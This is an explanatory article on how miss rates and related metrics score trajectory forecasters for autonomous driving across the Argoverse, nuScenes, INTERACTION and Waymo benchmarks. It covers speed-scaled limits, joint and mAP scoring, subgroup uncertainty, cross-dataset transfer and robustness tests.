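Waymo's limits scale with an agent's initial speed, so they can be tight for an agent that ends up moving fast. A car waiting at a red light gets the smallest limits, which at eight seconds are 3 metres along its direction of travel and 1.5 metres across it. If the car pulls away at a steady 1.5 m/s², it travels 48 metres in those eight seconds. A forecast that assumed 1.6 m/s² would put it 3.2 metres too far ahead and count as a miss. A car that arrives at 12 m/s and brakes to a standstill gets the full limits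 of 6 metres along and 3 metres across.

### Rules for the whole path and for the final speed

An endpoint rule takes no account of how the agent got there. Suppose a forecast cuts the inside of a bend, with errors of 1 metre, 3 metres and 1 metre at three successive steps. With a 2-metre limit on the endpoint, this is a hit. On nuScenes it is a miss, because there the largest error at any step has to stay within 2 metres. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving based on Multi-Head Attention* (2020) writes the condition for a miss as

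minₖ maxₜ ‖ŝₖ(t) − s(t)‖ ≥ d,

taken over the K most probable trajectories. *ParallelNet* (2022) gives the same rule for the nuScenes challenge server, with "greater than" in place of "at least", and *GC-GAT* (2025) still uses it. Since the endpoint is one of the steps, the nuScenes rule can never produce fewer misses than an endpoint rule with the same limit, horizon and trajectories.

Waymo checks predicted trajectories only at 3, 5 and 8 seconds, and looks for a hit at each time separately. One trajectory can therefore count as the hit at 3 seconds and another as the hit at 8, even if no single trajectory is right at both. On nuScenes, one trajectory has to stay close to the actual path throughout.

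INTERACTION is a dataset of drone recordings from places where drivers negotiate a lot, such as roundabouts. Its miss rule, which *FJMP* (2022) sets out in an appendix, allows an error of up to 1 metre across the agent's heading. The limit along the heading rises from 1 metre to 2 metres between 1.4 and 11 m/s, the same two speeds that Waymo uses, but it depends on the agent's recorded speed at the end of the horizon. For an agent at constant speed, this limit is identical to Waymo's at three seconds. The car pulling away from the lights gets a looser limit than its starting speed would give, and the braking car gets a tighter one.

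| Benchmark | Horizon | Where the evaluator checks | Limit | Speed that sets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 1 | 3 s | endpoint | 2 m in any direction | none |
| Argoverse 2 | 6 s | endpoint | 2 m in any direction | none |
| nuScenes | 6 s | every step | 2 m in any direction | none |
| INTERACTION | 3 s | endpoint | 1 m across, 1 to 2 m along | final |
| Waymo | 8 s | 3, 5 and 8 s | 0.5 to 3 m across, 1 to 6 m along | initial |

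### One forecast for several agents at once

A forecaster can be right about each of two agents without predicting what they do together. Suppose a car is about to turn across a crossing where a pedestrian is standing. The forecaster predicts two joint futures. In one, the car turns while the pedestrian waits, and in the other, the pedestrian crosses while the car waits. In the recording, both wait. Scored separately, each agent counts as a hit because it waits in one of the two futures, even though neither future has both of them waiting.

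Waymo's interaction challenge uses a joint miss rate to score forecasts for pairs of interacting agents. A submission can include up to six joint forecasts per pair. A joint forecast is a hit only if each agent's predicted position is within that agent's error limits at the given time, and the pair is a miss if none of its forecasts is a hit. Waymo counts each pair under the rarer of its two agent types, so a car and a cyclist count as a cyclist case.

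The joint rule makes the limit of six futures more restrictive, since six trajectories for each of two agents combine into 36 pairs. Ettinger and colleagues' 2021 baseline forecast the agents separately and kept the six pairs with the highest product of probabilities. At eight seconds, it missed 67% of vehicle pairs in the interactive test set, compared with 24% of single vehicles in the standard one. The joint rule explains only part of the gap, because the interactive scenes are harder and the researchers had not trained the model to forecast jointly.

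An average over agents can hide this kind of failure. *Mode Collapse Happens* (2025) compares two forecasts for an intersection where two of the three vehicles interact. The forecasts have similar mean endpoint errors, but only one predicts the interaction correctly. The joint miss rate would differ between them only if the incorrectly predicted interaction put an endpoint outside its limits.

### Two forecasters with the same average

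Suppose three forecasters each make predictions for the same 100 scenes. Forecaster A is always moderately wrong. B is usually very accurate but badly wrong in ten scenes, and C's error is slightly over the 2-metre limit in twenty.

| Forecaster | Endpoint errors | Mean error | Misses, 1 m limit | Misses, 2 m limit | Misses, 3 m limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 m in all 100 | 1.5 m | 100% | 0% | 0% |
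| B | 0.5 m in 90, 10.5 m in 10 | 1.5 m | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| C | 0.5 m in 80, 2.1 m in 20 | 0.82 m | 20% | 20% | 0% |

A and B have the same average error, and only the miss count shows that B is wrong by more than two car lengths in one scene out of ten. But counting misses ignores the size of each error. C has the lowest mean error and the highest miss rate at 2 metres, because an error of 2.1 metres counts as much as one of 10.5 metres. A limit of 3 metres would remove all of C's misses and none of B's.

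If an evaluator plots the miss rate against the limit d, the area under the curve is exactly the mean error. For B, the miss rate is 100% up to 0.5 metres and 10% from there to 10.5 metres, so the area is 0.5 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.5 metres.

The mean limits the miss rate, but only loosely. With a mean error of 1.5 metres, at most 1.5 / 2 = 75% of cases can have an error above 2 metres. Dividing the mean by the miss rate gives the largest possible average error among the misses, which is 15 metres for B and 4.1 metres for C. The actual averages are 10.5 and 2.1 metres.

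Real forecasters differ in the same way, though less dramatically. On the Argoverse 2 leaderboard of 21 December 2022, which Wilson and colleagues reproduce, the challenge winner BANet and an ensemble version of GANet both had a minFDE of 1.36 metres. BANet's miss rate was 19% and the GANet ensemble's was 17%, a difference of roughly 500 scenarios in a test set of about 25,000. GoRela had a lower minFDE than THOMAS, 1.48 metres against 1.51, but a higher miss rate, 22% against 20%.

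Counting misses also limits the effect of bad data because, as Ettinger and colleagues note, the miss rate is tolerant of outliers. If the tracking software confuses two cars in one recording out of 100 and the "ground truth" jumps 200 metres away, the mean error rises by about 2 metres and the miss rate by at most one percentage point. Such mistakes do happen, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they had too many trajectories to check them all.

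### The safety argument for counting

A planner can only account for futures that the forecaster predicts. Suppose a cyclist ahead of the ego vehicle is about to swerve left around a pothole, but all six predicted trajectories show the cyclist riding straight on. The planner checks its candidate paths against those six and classifies overtaking as safe. Nothing in the forecast would make it leave a wider gap, however carefully it weighs the predicted risks.

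For planning, it matters whether any of the predicted trajectories was roughly right. The difference between an error of 1.5 metres and one of 0.5 metres is often unimportant, since the planner already keeps some margin around other road users. Ettinger and colleagues describe the Argoverse approach as a kind of detection whose target is a future location. On that view, a miss is like failing to detect a pedestrian in the camera images.

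The comparison is useful but too pessimistic in one way. A forecaster runs many times while the car drives, so a turn missing from the first forecast may appear a second and a half later, when the agent has started to slow down. With a six-second horizon, the planner still has four and a half seconds left. A single miss at a long horizon therefore often reduces the warning time without eliminating it.

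In another way it is too optimistic. Like minFDE, a hit takes no account of probability, so the close trajectory may be one that the planner ignores as too unlikely or never receives. (A later section asks which dangerous errors the miss rate fails to register.)

### From misses to mean average precision

Waymo addresses the neglect of probabilities with a second measure that uses the miss as a building block. Mean average precision, or mAP, comes from object detection, where a program has to find objects in an image and say how confident it is in each. For trajectories, Waymo describes the following procedure:

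1. The evaluator sorts the agents by the shape of their recorded path into eight groups: stationary, straight, straight-left, straight-right, left, right, left U-turn and right U-turn.
2. Within each group, the evaluator puts all the trajectories for all the agents in one list, with the highest confidence first.
3. Each trajectory within the limits is a hit, but only the most confident hit for each agent counts as a true positive. Every other trajectory is a false positive.
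4. Going down the list, the evaluator computes the precision (the share of trajectories so far that are true positives) and the recall (the share of agents with a true positive so far).
5. The average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP is the mean over the groups.

In step 5, the evaluator first replaces each precision with the highest value found at that recall or any greater one.

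Suppose a group contains two agents with two predicted trajectories each. Both of agent 1's trajectories are within the limits, with confidences of 0.6 and 0.4. Agent 2 has one trajectory outside the limits, with confidence 0.7, and one within them, with confidence 0.3.

| Confidence | Agent | Result | Recall | Precision for mAP | Precision for soft mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2 | miss | 0% | 0 | 0 |
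| 0.6 | 1 | hit | 50% | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0.4 | 1 | second hit | 50% | 1/3 | ignored |
| 0.3 | 2 | hit | 100% | 2/4 | 2/3 |

The miss rate is zero, because both agents have a hit. The average precision is only 0.5, because the trajectory ranked first by confidence is wrong. If the forecaster had given agent 2's correct trajectory 0.7 and the wrong one 0.3, the average precision would have been 1, and the miss rate would still have been zero.

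Soft mAP differs from standard mAP only in how it treats the second hit. Standard mAP counts that trajectory as a false positive even though it was right, while soft mAP leaves it out, which raises the average precision in the example to 0.67. This matters at eight seconds because the limits for a fast agent are then so wide that two forecasts at slightly different speeds can easily both be hits.

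Grouping trajectories by shape gives rare manoeuvres more weight. If 1% of vehicles make a left U-turn, they account for 1% of the cases in the vehicle miss rate but one eighth of the vehicle mAP. Waymo computes mAP for each of three agent types at each of three prediction times, then averages the results, so one leaderboard figure can combine up to 72 average precisions. A team cannot tell from that figure whether it lost points on cyclists turning left or on cars going straight.

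Miss rate and mAP also react differently to extra guesses. Adding a trajectory to an unchanged set can turn a miss into a hit but never the reverse, so the miss rate falls or stays the same as K grows. In tests by Ettinger and colleagues, mAP was highest with three trajectories at 3 and 5 seconds and with six at 8 seconds, while minADE continued to fall as trajectories were added. They present mAP as a check on the calibration of the confidence scores, but the calculation uses only the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave mAP unchanged. mAP therefore measures how well a forecaster ranks its trajectories, while a planner that multiplies probabilities by the harm of a collision also needs those probabilities to be accurate.

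In its first interaction challenge in 2021, Waymo ranked entries by mAP, according to its *Interaction Prediction* page for that year. By 2025 it ranked them by soft mAP. The miss rate was the secondary measure in both years.

### Miss rates since 2019

On Argoverse 2, published miss rates have fallen by more than two thirds from the strongest early baseline. All results in the next table use K = 6 and the 2-metre limit.

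| Result | Forecaster | minFDE | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline released with the dataset | nearest neighbour | 4.94 m | 60% |
| Baseline released with the dataset | WIMP | 2.90 m | 42% |
| Leaderboard, December 2022 | BANet | 1.36 m | 19% |
| Leaderboard, December 2022 | GANet, single model | 1.34 m | 17% |
| Published in 2026 | MoCAR | 1.17 m | 13% |

The nearest-neighbour method finds the most similar past tracks in the training data and copies what happened next. WIMP is a neural network that uses the map and the other agents' tracks. Both baseline results cover only vehicles, buses and motorcyclists in an early release of the data, so the fall from 42% to 19% is only a rough measure of progress.

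BANet won the 2022 Argoverse challenge without having the lowest minFDE or the lowest miss rate. Argoverse ranks entries by brier-minFDE (explained in the section on calibration), which adds a penalty when the best trajectory has a low probability.

Miss rates have fallen more slowly in absolute terms since 2022, but the gap of four to six percentage points between the 2022 entries and MoCAR is far too large to be explained by chance. With 25,000 independent scenarios and a miss rate of 15%, the standard error is √(0.15 × 0.85 / 25,000), or about 0.2 percentage points. When two entries are only one point apart, rounding to whole percentages is a bigger problem than sampling error.

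Waymo's benchmark began with high miss rates too. Ettinger and colleagues tested a model that assumes constant velocity and a neural network that read each agent's past track. At eight seconds on the standard test set, they found:

| Forecaster | K | Vehicles | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1 | 95% | 60% | 83% |
| Neural network, 2021 | 6 | 24% | 13% | 28% |

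On the validation data, the network missed 67% of vehicles when it had only their past tracks. Adding the map reduced this to 32%, and adding traffic lights and interactions between agents reduced it to 25%. Much of the drivers' apparent unpredictability therefore came from the first version's lack of information.

Recent single models such as TrajFlow and ModeSeq have miss rates of about 12% on the Waymo test set. These rates are not directly comparable with the 2021 figures, which are for eight seconds only, because the challenge averages results over three prediction times and three agent types. Weighting the types equally also gives cyclists far more influence than their share of the agents would. The 2021 network's rates for the three types average 22% this way, although most of the agents are vehicles.

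### Reading a published miss rate

Changing K, the number of trajectories a model is allowed to predict, can alter its miss rate more than several years of research. BANet missed 60% of cases with one trajectory and 19% with six. On Argoverse 1, the nearest-neighbour baseline of Chang and colleagues missed 87% with one trajectory, 70% with three and 54% with six. *Stay on Track* (2023) reports MR1, the miss rate for the single most probable trajectory. A reader who overlooked the "1" and compared the figure with a leaderboard score for K = 6 would think the model far worse than it was.

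The forecast horizon and the choice of scenes also affect the miss rate. A constant-velocity forecast missed 83% of cases on Argoverse 1 and 89% on Argoverse 2. Its average endpoint error more than doubled, from 7.89 to 17.44 metres, because Argoverse 2 requires forecasts twice as far ahead and has more unusual motion. When nearly every case is already a miss, the rate can hardly rise further, so the average error is a better measure of how much harder the task has become.

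Papers sometimes count misses with a different limit from the one the dataset's name suggests. *FJMP* applies INTERACTION's rule to Argoverse 2 in its main results, on the grounds that a speed-dependent rule is more robust. A separate table gives the model's miss rate under Argoverse's own rule as 25.9%. That figure comes from joint forecasts for all the scored agents, so it is not comparable to the 17% that GANet achieved in the same year.

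Some variations in the definition change what a miss rate means. If researchers average misses over all K trajectories, a forecaster with one hit among six scores 83% for that case, where the usual rule gives zero. This penalises a forecaster for offering different futures. If a paper reports the share of hits instead, a higher number is better. Waymo's rule depends on direction, speed and time, so a paper that describes it as a flat limit of 2 metres is incomplete. The two worked cases at 5 m/s show that this omission can turn a hit into a miss or a miss into a hit.

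Planning researchers also use the term "miss" for the ego vehicle's own planned path. *Unified Prediction and Planning via Conflict-Aware Disjoint Parameter Training* (2026) counts a plan as a miss if its last point is more than 0.5 (presumably metres) from the last point of the recorded path. Like a plan's displacement error, such a miss shows only that the plan differed from the path one human driver took.

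The official descriptions of Waymo's miss rule differ on which heading to use when separating errors along the direction of travel from errors across it. Ettinger and colleagues use the agent's heading at the start of the forecast, whereas Waymo's challenge pages use its recorded heading at the time being scored. The choice makes no difference for a car that goes straight, but it can for one that turns. Suppose a car arrives at 12 m/s, slows, and turns left through 90 degrees, and the forecast puts it 5 metres too far along the new road after eight seconds. With the later heading, the error is 5 metres along the direction of travel, within the limit of 6, so the forecast is a hit. With the earlier heading, the same error is 5 metres across, which exceeds the limit of 3, so the forecast is a miss.

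The descriptions also differ on speed, since the challenge pages scale both limits by the agent's overall initial speed, but the paper scales each limit by the speed in its own direction. Taken literally, the paper's rule would keep the sideways limit near its minimum for almost every car, because cars barely move sideways. At eight seconds, the sideways limit for a car that started at 12 m/s would be 1.5 metres instead of 3. Leaderboard scores presumably follow the challenge pages, but a researcher who wrote an evaluation program from the paper alone could get a different miss rate for the same forecasts.

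## How much does the miss rate change between traffic scenarios?

An overall miss rate can be low even if the forecaster fails in most scenes of one kind. Suppose 95% of the scenes in a test set are easy and the forecaster misses 5% of them. The other 5% are hard, and it misses 60% of those. The overall rate is 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 60% = 7.75%. A new version that missed 4% of the easy scenes and 75% of the hard ones would have a lower overall rate, 7.55%, despite being worse in the hard scenes.

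The overall miss rate also depends on the mix of scenes. If hard scenes made up 20% of the test set instead of 5%, the first version's overall rate would be 16%. To compare results from two test sets, an evaluator can calculate the miss rate for each group of scenes, then average those rates using the same weights for both sets.

### Ways to divide a test set

*Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three ways to test robustness: dividing existing test data into groups, altering the data, and testing on data from a different source. Dividing the data takes the least effort because it needs no new recordings.

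| Division | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Manoeuvre | Whether turns cause more misses than straight driving | Differences within a group, since braking and accelerating cars can both count as "straight" |
| Agent type | Whether cyclists cause more misses than cars | Whether the cause is behaviour, speed or the error limit |
| Road layout | Trouble with unusual junctions or bends | Whether the unusual places are also dangerous |
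| Speed | How quickly errors grow with distance travelled | Whether speed matters or the kind of road that allows it |
| Interaction | Failures when agents respond to each other | How much is due to a stricter joint score |
| Density | Trouble in crowded scenes | Which of the many agents matter |
| Risk | Performance in near misses | Anything the risk formula leaves out |

Evaluators label each manoeuvre from the agent's recorded future path, so a planner does not have labels such as "left U-turn" while driving. It does have the agent's current speed and the road layout, and could drive more cautiously where the miss rate for those conditions is high.

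The scenario groups also overlap. Cars on a freeway are fast, mostly go straight and seldom meet pedestrians, so any of these features could explain a low miss rate there. *How Does Traffic Environment Quantitatively Affect the Autonomous Driving Prediction?* (Shao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) compared many such features at intersections and found that the motion of the agent being forecast had a relatively strong effect on the error.

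### How certain is the miss rate of a small group?

Dividing a test set makes each group smaller and its miss rate less certain. If a forecaster misses 12 of 40 scenes, the measured rate is 30%. A common 95% confidence interval for a proportion p from n cases is the Wilson score interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

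If a model misses in 12 of 40 scenes, its miss rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of 18% to 45%. With 1,200 misses in 4,000 scenes, the rate would still be 30%, but the interval would narrow to 28.6% to 31.4%.

The formula assumes that the cases are independent, which often isn't true of driving data. Ettinger and colleagues made Waymo's standard validation scenes by cutting 20-second recordings into 9.1-second windows that start at 0, 5 and 10 seconds. Neighbouring windows overlap by about four seconds, and each window can include eight scored agents, so forty cases might come from only a few recordings. Evaluators can allow for this by repeatedly drawing whole recordings at random, with replacement, and measuring how much the miss rate varies between draws.

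An evaluator should report the worst group's miss rate alongside the mean, but that group ranks worst partly by chance. If 20 groups of 40 scenes each all had a true miss rate of 30%, the worst would typically have 17 or 18 misses, or about 44%. Testing a second sample of scenes from that group would help show whether its true miss rate is higher than the others'.

Evaluators also need to set the groups and error limits before they look at the results, because the limits can change which group has the highest miss rate.

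### Agent types and the meaning of two metres

Wilson and colleagues broke down the miss rate of their nearest-neighbour baseline on an early release of Argoverse 2. The rates below use K = 6 and a 2-metre limit, and the intervals come from the formula above.

| Agent type | Cases | Miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 8,713 | 70% | 69–71% |
| Bus | 439 | 73% | 69–77% |
| Motorcyclist | 39 | 61% | 45–75% |
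| Cyclist | 87 | 42% | 32–52% |
| Pedestrian | 677 | 17% | 14–20% |

The data include only 39 motorcyclists, too few to show whether they are easier to forecast than cars. The difference between pedestrians and cars is far too large to be chance, but much of it comes from speed. Over the six-second horizon, a pedestrian at 1.4 m/s walks 8.4 metres, so an error of 2 metres is 24% of the distance, or 1.4 seconds of walking. A car on a freeway at 30 m/s covers 180 metres, so the same error is 1.1% of the distance, or 0.07 seconds of driving.

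Two metres can also separate a pedestrian on the kerb from one in front of the ego vehicle, while an error of that size along a freeway lane hardly matters. Wilson and colleagues warn that the low pedestrian errors don't mean the problem is solved, because a small error for a pedestrian can be more critical than a larger one for a vehicle.

Waymo's speed-scaled limits reduce this imbalance. At eight seconds, the pedestrian's limit along the direction of travel is 3 metres, or 27% of the distance walked, and the freeway car's is 6 metres, or 2.5% of the distance driven. Relative to distance, the pedestrian's limit is about 11 times as large as the car's, compared with 21 times under a fixed limit. The limits stop growing at 11 m/s (40 km/h), so the freeway car has the same limit as a car at that speed. A prediction can still count as a hit if it is two seconds off on when a pedestrian will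 step off the kerb.

The miss rates of more recent forecasters also vary by agent type under Waymo's limits. Feng, Bahari and colleagues (2024), in *UniTraj*, tested two of these forecasters on the Waymo validation data. MTR, which won Waymo's 2022 challenge, missed 16% of vehicles, 7% of pedestrians and 19% of cyclists. The team's own version of Wayformer missed 14%, 9% and 21%. Cyclists had the highest miss rate with both forecasters, as they did with the 2021 baseline, but on Argoverse 2 their rate was much lower than that of vehicles. Argoverse 2's fixed limit is easier to meet for slower agents, which probably explains part of this reversal, though the forecasters and scenes also differ.

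### Manoeuvres and rare cases

Between 54% and 68% of the vehicle trajectories in the Waymo data, Argoverse 2 and nuScenes are straight, so an overall score depends mainly on straight driving. Feng and colleagues sorted trajectories by Waymo's eight shapes and reported brier-minFDE for each, which is minFDE plus a penalty of up to 1 when the best trajectory has a low probability. This shows where errors are large, but not how often they exceed a limit. AutoBot, in the first column of results, is a much smaller forecaster than MTR.

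| Manoeuvre | AutoBot on Waymo | MTR on Waymo | MTR on nuScenes, trained on nuScenes | MTR on nuScenes, trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 1.50 | 1.09 | 2.15 | 2.23 |
| Straight | 2.21 | 2.13 | 2.58 | 2.31 |
| Straight-left | 2.69 | 2.90 | 4.26 | 3.06 |
| Straight-right | 2.77 | 2.86 | 4.85 | 3.13 |
| Left turn | 2.69 | 2.64 | 4.85 | 2.82 |
| Right turn | 2.99 | 2.83 | 4.82 | 3.53 |
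| Left U-turn | 4.32 | 4.58 | 5.17 | 2.10 |
| Right U-turn | 8.06 | 5.96 | 8.13 | 2.98 |
| All | 2.47 | 2.12 | 2.86 | 2.27 |

On the Waymo data, MTR scores better than AutoBot overall but worse on left U-turns and both kinds of slightly curved path. On nuScenes, adding the other two datasets to the training data reduced the error by 42% for left turns but only 10% for straight driving. The improvement for U-turns appears even larger, but U-turns are rare in all three datasets, so those figures are probably imprecise.

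An ordinary car that brakes hard for no visible reason can be a rare and difficult case, even without a rare shape. To find such cases, Feng and colleagues extrapolated each past track with a Kalman filter, a standard method of estimating motion from noisy measurements, and measured the distance between the filter's endpoint and the real one. A large distance means that continuing the past motion would have given a bad forecast.

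Training on all three datasets lowered MTR's brier-minFDE on nuScenes from 2.73 to 2.23 for cases with a distance below 30 metres and from 4.52 to 2.97 for those between 30 and 50 metres, but only from 4.25 to 4.20 for those between 50 and 100 metres. Feng and colleagues attribute the improvement in medium-difficulty cases to the combined training set, which contained many more of them. Collecting more data from ordinary driving may therefore do little to improve predictions in the hardest cases.

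### Interacting agents

The full version of Ettinger and colleagues' 2021 network missed 25% of single vehicles on Waymo's standard validation set and 66% of vehicle pairs on the interactive one. The second figure is a joint miss rate, so the gap reflects the change in metric as well as any difference in scenario difficulty.

The joint requirement could raise the miss rate even if the scenes were no harder. If the network missed each vehicle independently with a probability of 25%, it would miss at least one of the two in 1 − 0.75² = 44% of pairs. The remaining 22 points would come from harder scenes, the limit of six joint forecasts and the lack of joint training. Misses in the same scene are probably not independent, so this split is approximate.

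The supplement to the 2021 paper gives a fairer comparison by scoring each agent separately in both sets and counting how often the most confident trajectory overlaps another road user's recorded position. This rate rose from 27.9% in the standard set to 36.3% in the interactive set for vehicles, from 22.9% to 32.3% for pedestrians, and from 22.1% to 25.6% for cyclists. The interactive scenes were harder on this measure, but by much less than the two miss rates suggest. Some of the increase may come from agents being closer together, which makes the same error more likely to cause an overlap.

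Joint training slightly reduced the average error for vehicle pairs at eight seconds, from 4.16 to 3.81 metres, in a simpler network that had no map or traffic-light data and did not model wider interactions.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Feng and colleagues converted three datasets to the same format, with two seconds of past motion, a six-second horizon and matching map detail. They then trained forecasters on each dataset and tested them on all three. These are Wayformer's miss rates for vehicles, with K = 6 and a 2-metre limit:

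| Training data | Trajectories | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 32,000 | 42% | 61% | 73% |
| Argoverse 2 | 180,000 | 48% | 28% | 61% |
| Waymo | 1.8 million | 44% | 45% | 25% |
| All three | 2.0 million | 27% | 23% | 22% |

The miss rate on Waymo data more than doubled when the model was trained on Argoverse 2 instead of Waymo. On nuScenes, training on Waymo worked almost as well as training on nuScenes itself, partly because nuScenes is so small. Even when Feng and colleagues trained AutoBot on the same number of trajectories from each dataset (30,000), the model trained on Waymo had the lowest average error across the three, which they attribute to the greater variety of Waymo's scenes.

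Judged by miss rate, pedestrian forecasts seemed to transfer much better. AutoBot's miss rate on Waymo pedestrians was 14% when it was trained on Waymo data and 16% when it was trained on Argoverse 2. But its minFDE rose by 37%, from 1.28 to 1.75 metres. Most of the larger errors evidently stayed below the 2-metre limit, so the miss rate rose only slightly.

Datasets differ in how companies label and process them as well as in how people drive. To reduce the effect of labeling and processing, Feng and colleagues compared cities within one dataset, nuPlan. AutoBot trained on Pittsburgh data had a brier-minFDE of 2.4 in Pittsburgh, 2.7 in Boston and 3.5 in Singapore, where people drive on the left. Driving on the left is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the model trained on Boston data did worse in Pittsburgh (4.1) than in Singapore (3.4).

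Changing the forecast horizon can raise the miss rate more than changing the dataset. Wilson and colleagues trained WIMP on three-second forecasts from Argoverse 1. Its miss rate was 12% on that dataset and 26% on Argoverse 2 at the same horizon. For six-second forecasts on Argoverse 2, its miss rate was 77%, compared with 43% for a version trained on six-second forecasts.

Retraining a forecaster for a new place can also make it worse in the old one. Feng and colleagues trained AutoBot on Argoverse 2 and then continued its training on Waymo data. Its brier-minFDE improved by 2.06 on the Waymo data but worsened by 0.98 on Argoverse 2. Wang and colleagues similarly say that aiming for the best score on a single benchmark can worsen performance elsewhere.

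### Holding out risky scenes

An evaluator can also create a difficult test from one dataset by keeping some kinds of scene out of training. In *SafeShift*, Stoler, Navarro and colleagues (2023) chose those scenes by risk. They scored about 170,000 Waymo scenes on measures such as the time left before a collision and the braking needed to avoid one. They also calculated what would have happened if each driver had continued along the lane at the same speed, as a distracted driver might. A scene in which someone braked just in time could therefore get a high risk score even though nothing went wrong.

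Stoler and colleagues trained MTR on less risky scenes and tested it on the riskiest 20%. Its endpoint error was 1.59 metres in both groups, but the average number of collisions between a predicted trajectory and other agents' recorded paths rose from 0.044 in the less risky scenes to 0.100 in the riskiest. Agents in risky scenes are probably closer together, so an error of the same size more often puts a predicted car where another road user is. They report no miss rate, but their result shows that one group of scenes can be more dangerous than another without having a larger average error.

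Unfamiliar scenes are not necessarily risky. When the researchers instead held out scenes with unusual road shapes and similar features, MTR's endpoint error rose slightly, from 1.50 to 1.55 metres, but its collision figure fell from 0.060 to 0.051.

*ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach with three tests on about 45,000 Waymo scenes. The first holds out the 15% of scenes that are riskiest for the ego vehicle in particular. The second converts each map into a network of connected roads, groups similar networks and holds out the most distinctive groups. The paper's example of a held-out scene is a fast, straight road with few crossings, which looks simpler than the junctions used for training. The third, described below, concerns irrelevant agents.

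### Bending the road

In *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021) created unusual roads by altering those in Argoverse 1. They left the road behind the car unchanged, but shifted every map point that was more than 5 metres ahead of the car sideways, by an amount that depended on how far ahead it was. This produced single bends, double bends and ripples. In one example, the ripples swing the road 12 metres to one side and back every 59 metres.

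A sharp bend would be an unfair test if no car could take it at the recorded speed, so the researchers capped the car's past speed at √(μgR), where μ is the friction between tyres and road (set to 0.7), g is gravity and R is the radius of the tightest bend. For a radius of 20 metres, the cap is about 42 km/h. As a check, they ran a simple rule-based model that follows the centre of the lane, and it stayed on the road in almost every altered scene.

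For each scene, the program searched for the alteration that pushed the most forecast points off the road. Nobody had driven the altered roads, so there were no recorded trajectories to calculate a miss rate from. The researchers instead measured the share of scenes with at least one forecast point off the road. That share rose from 1% to 66% for LaneGCN, one of the best forecasters in Argoverse's 2020 challenge, and from 1% to 63% for WIMP.

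These results are for the worst alteration found in each scene, so LaneGCN's forecasts would leave the road less than 66% of the time in a new city. When the alterations were limited to single bends, 40% of its forecasts left the road. Forecasts also left the road at real locations, which the researchers found by searching maps of places such as New York and Paris for layouts similar to the altered ones.

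Training LaneGCN further on altered scenes reduced the share of scenes with off-road forecasts by 30% without making it less accurate on the original data. *Stay on Track* instead changed the coordinates, describing each position by its distance along the lane and its distance to the side, so that a bent lane becomes straight in the model's input. This cut off-road forecasts by more than 90% on the same kind of altered scenes.

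### Removing agents that should not matter

Deleting a parked car in a side street should not change the forecast for a car on the main road. To test this, Roelofs and colleagues asked five people to watch each Waymo validation recording and mark every agent that might affect how the self-driving car was driven. On average, 13% of agents were marked by at least one person. The researchers deleted the rest from the forecasting models' input and compared forecasts of the self-driving car's path before and after.

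Depending on the forecaster, the average error per scene changed by 0.07 to 0.23 metres, or 25% to 38% of the original minADE. Most scenes changed very little, but in some the error changed by more than a metre. In one scene, the forecaster no longer predicted the right turn the car had made. The most accurate forecaster was not always the most robust. Larger training sets improved robustness, as did randomly deleting irrelevant agents during training.

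The forecasts improved in many scenes and worsened in others, so Roelofs and colleagues averaged the size of the changes and ignored their direction. In a miss rate, changes in opposite directions could cancel out. If a forecaster misses 10 of 100 scenes, and deleting agents turns five misses into hits and five hits into misses, the rate stays at 10% even though ten results changed.

Researchers have since tried to keep irrelevant agents from affecting forecasts. *Super Agents and Confounders* (2026) describes one such method, CRiTIC, which uses past tracks to estimate which agents affect each other and suppresses information from the rest. The paper itself measures how much each surrounding agent contributes to a forecast, and tests a component that limits the information passed to the forecaster.

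Navarro and colleagues made the deletion test harder by training on scenes with fewer irrelevant agents and holding out the 15% of scenes with the most. They then deleted the irrelevant agents from the held-out scenes. The miss rates are far above leaderboard levels, so they are useful mainly for comparing forecasters within the study.

| Forecaster | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes, irrelevant agents deleted | Increase |
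|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without map or other agents | 66.8% | 74.7% | 7.9 points |
| SceneTransformer | 50.5% | 65.9% | 15.4 points |
| Wayformer | 41.4% | 53.5% | 12.1 points |
| AutoBot | 38.0% | 51.0% | 13.0 points |
| MTR | 39.9% | 50.1% | 10.2 points |

With a random split, the average miss rate rose by only 0.4 points. The crowded test uses different scenes and also deletes other agents from the input. The baseline never receives information about other agents, so its increase of 7.9 points must come from differences between the scenes. If those differences affected the other forecasters equally, the deletions would account for roughly 2 to 8 points of their increases.

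The baseline's miss rate increased the least but was by far the highest. Navarro and colleagues warn that a weak forecaster's performance may drop only slightly in unfamiliar scenes because it was already poor in familiar ones. They therefore score each forecaster both on how well it maintains its own performance and on how far it outperforms the baseline. MTR was best at maintaining its performance, and Wayformer outperformed the baseline by the most.

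## How can a forecaster tell that a situation is unfamiliar?

The tests in the last section compare forecasts with recordings, so they reveal a failure only afterwards. A car on the road needs a warning when it makes the forecast, and the predicted spread around each trajectory often doesn't provide one. Training fits that spread to the errors in the training data, so nothing forces it to widen in a scene unlike that data.

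*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) uses the example of a junction where snow changes road friction, visibility and how other drivers behave. Suppose a car approaches at 10 m/s and brakes as hard as its tyres allow. Its stopping distance is v²/(2μg), which is about 7 metres on a dry road (μ = 0.7) and 25 metres on snow (μ = 0.2). A forecaster trained on dry roads might predict a stop after 7 metres with a standard deviation of 1 metre. That spread could be accurate for dry roads, but on snow the car would stop 18 standard deviations beyond the predicted point.

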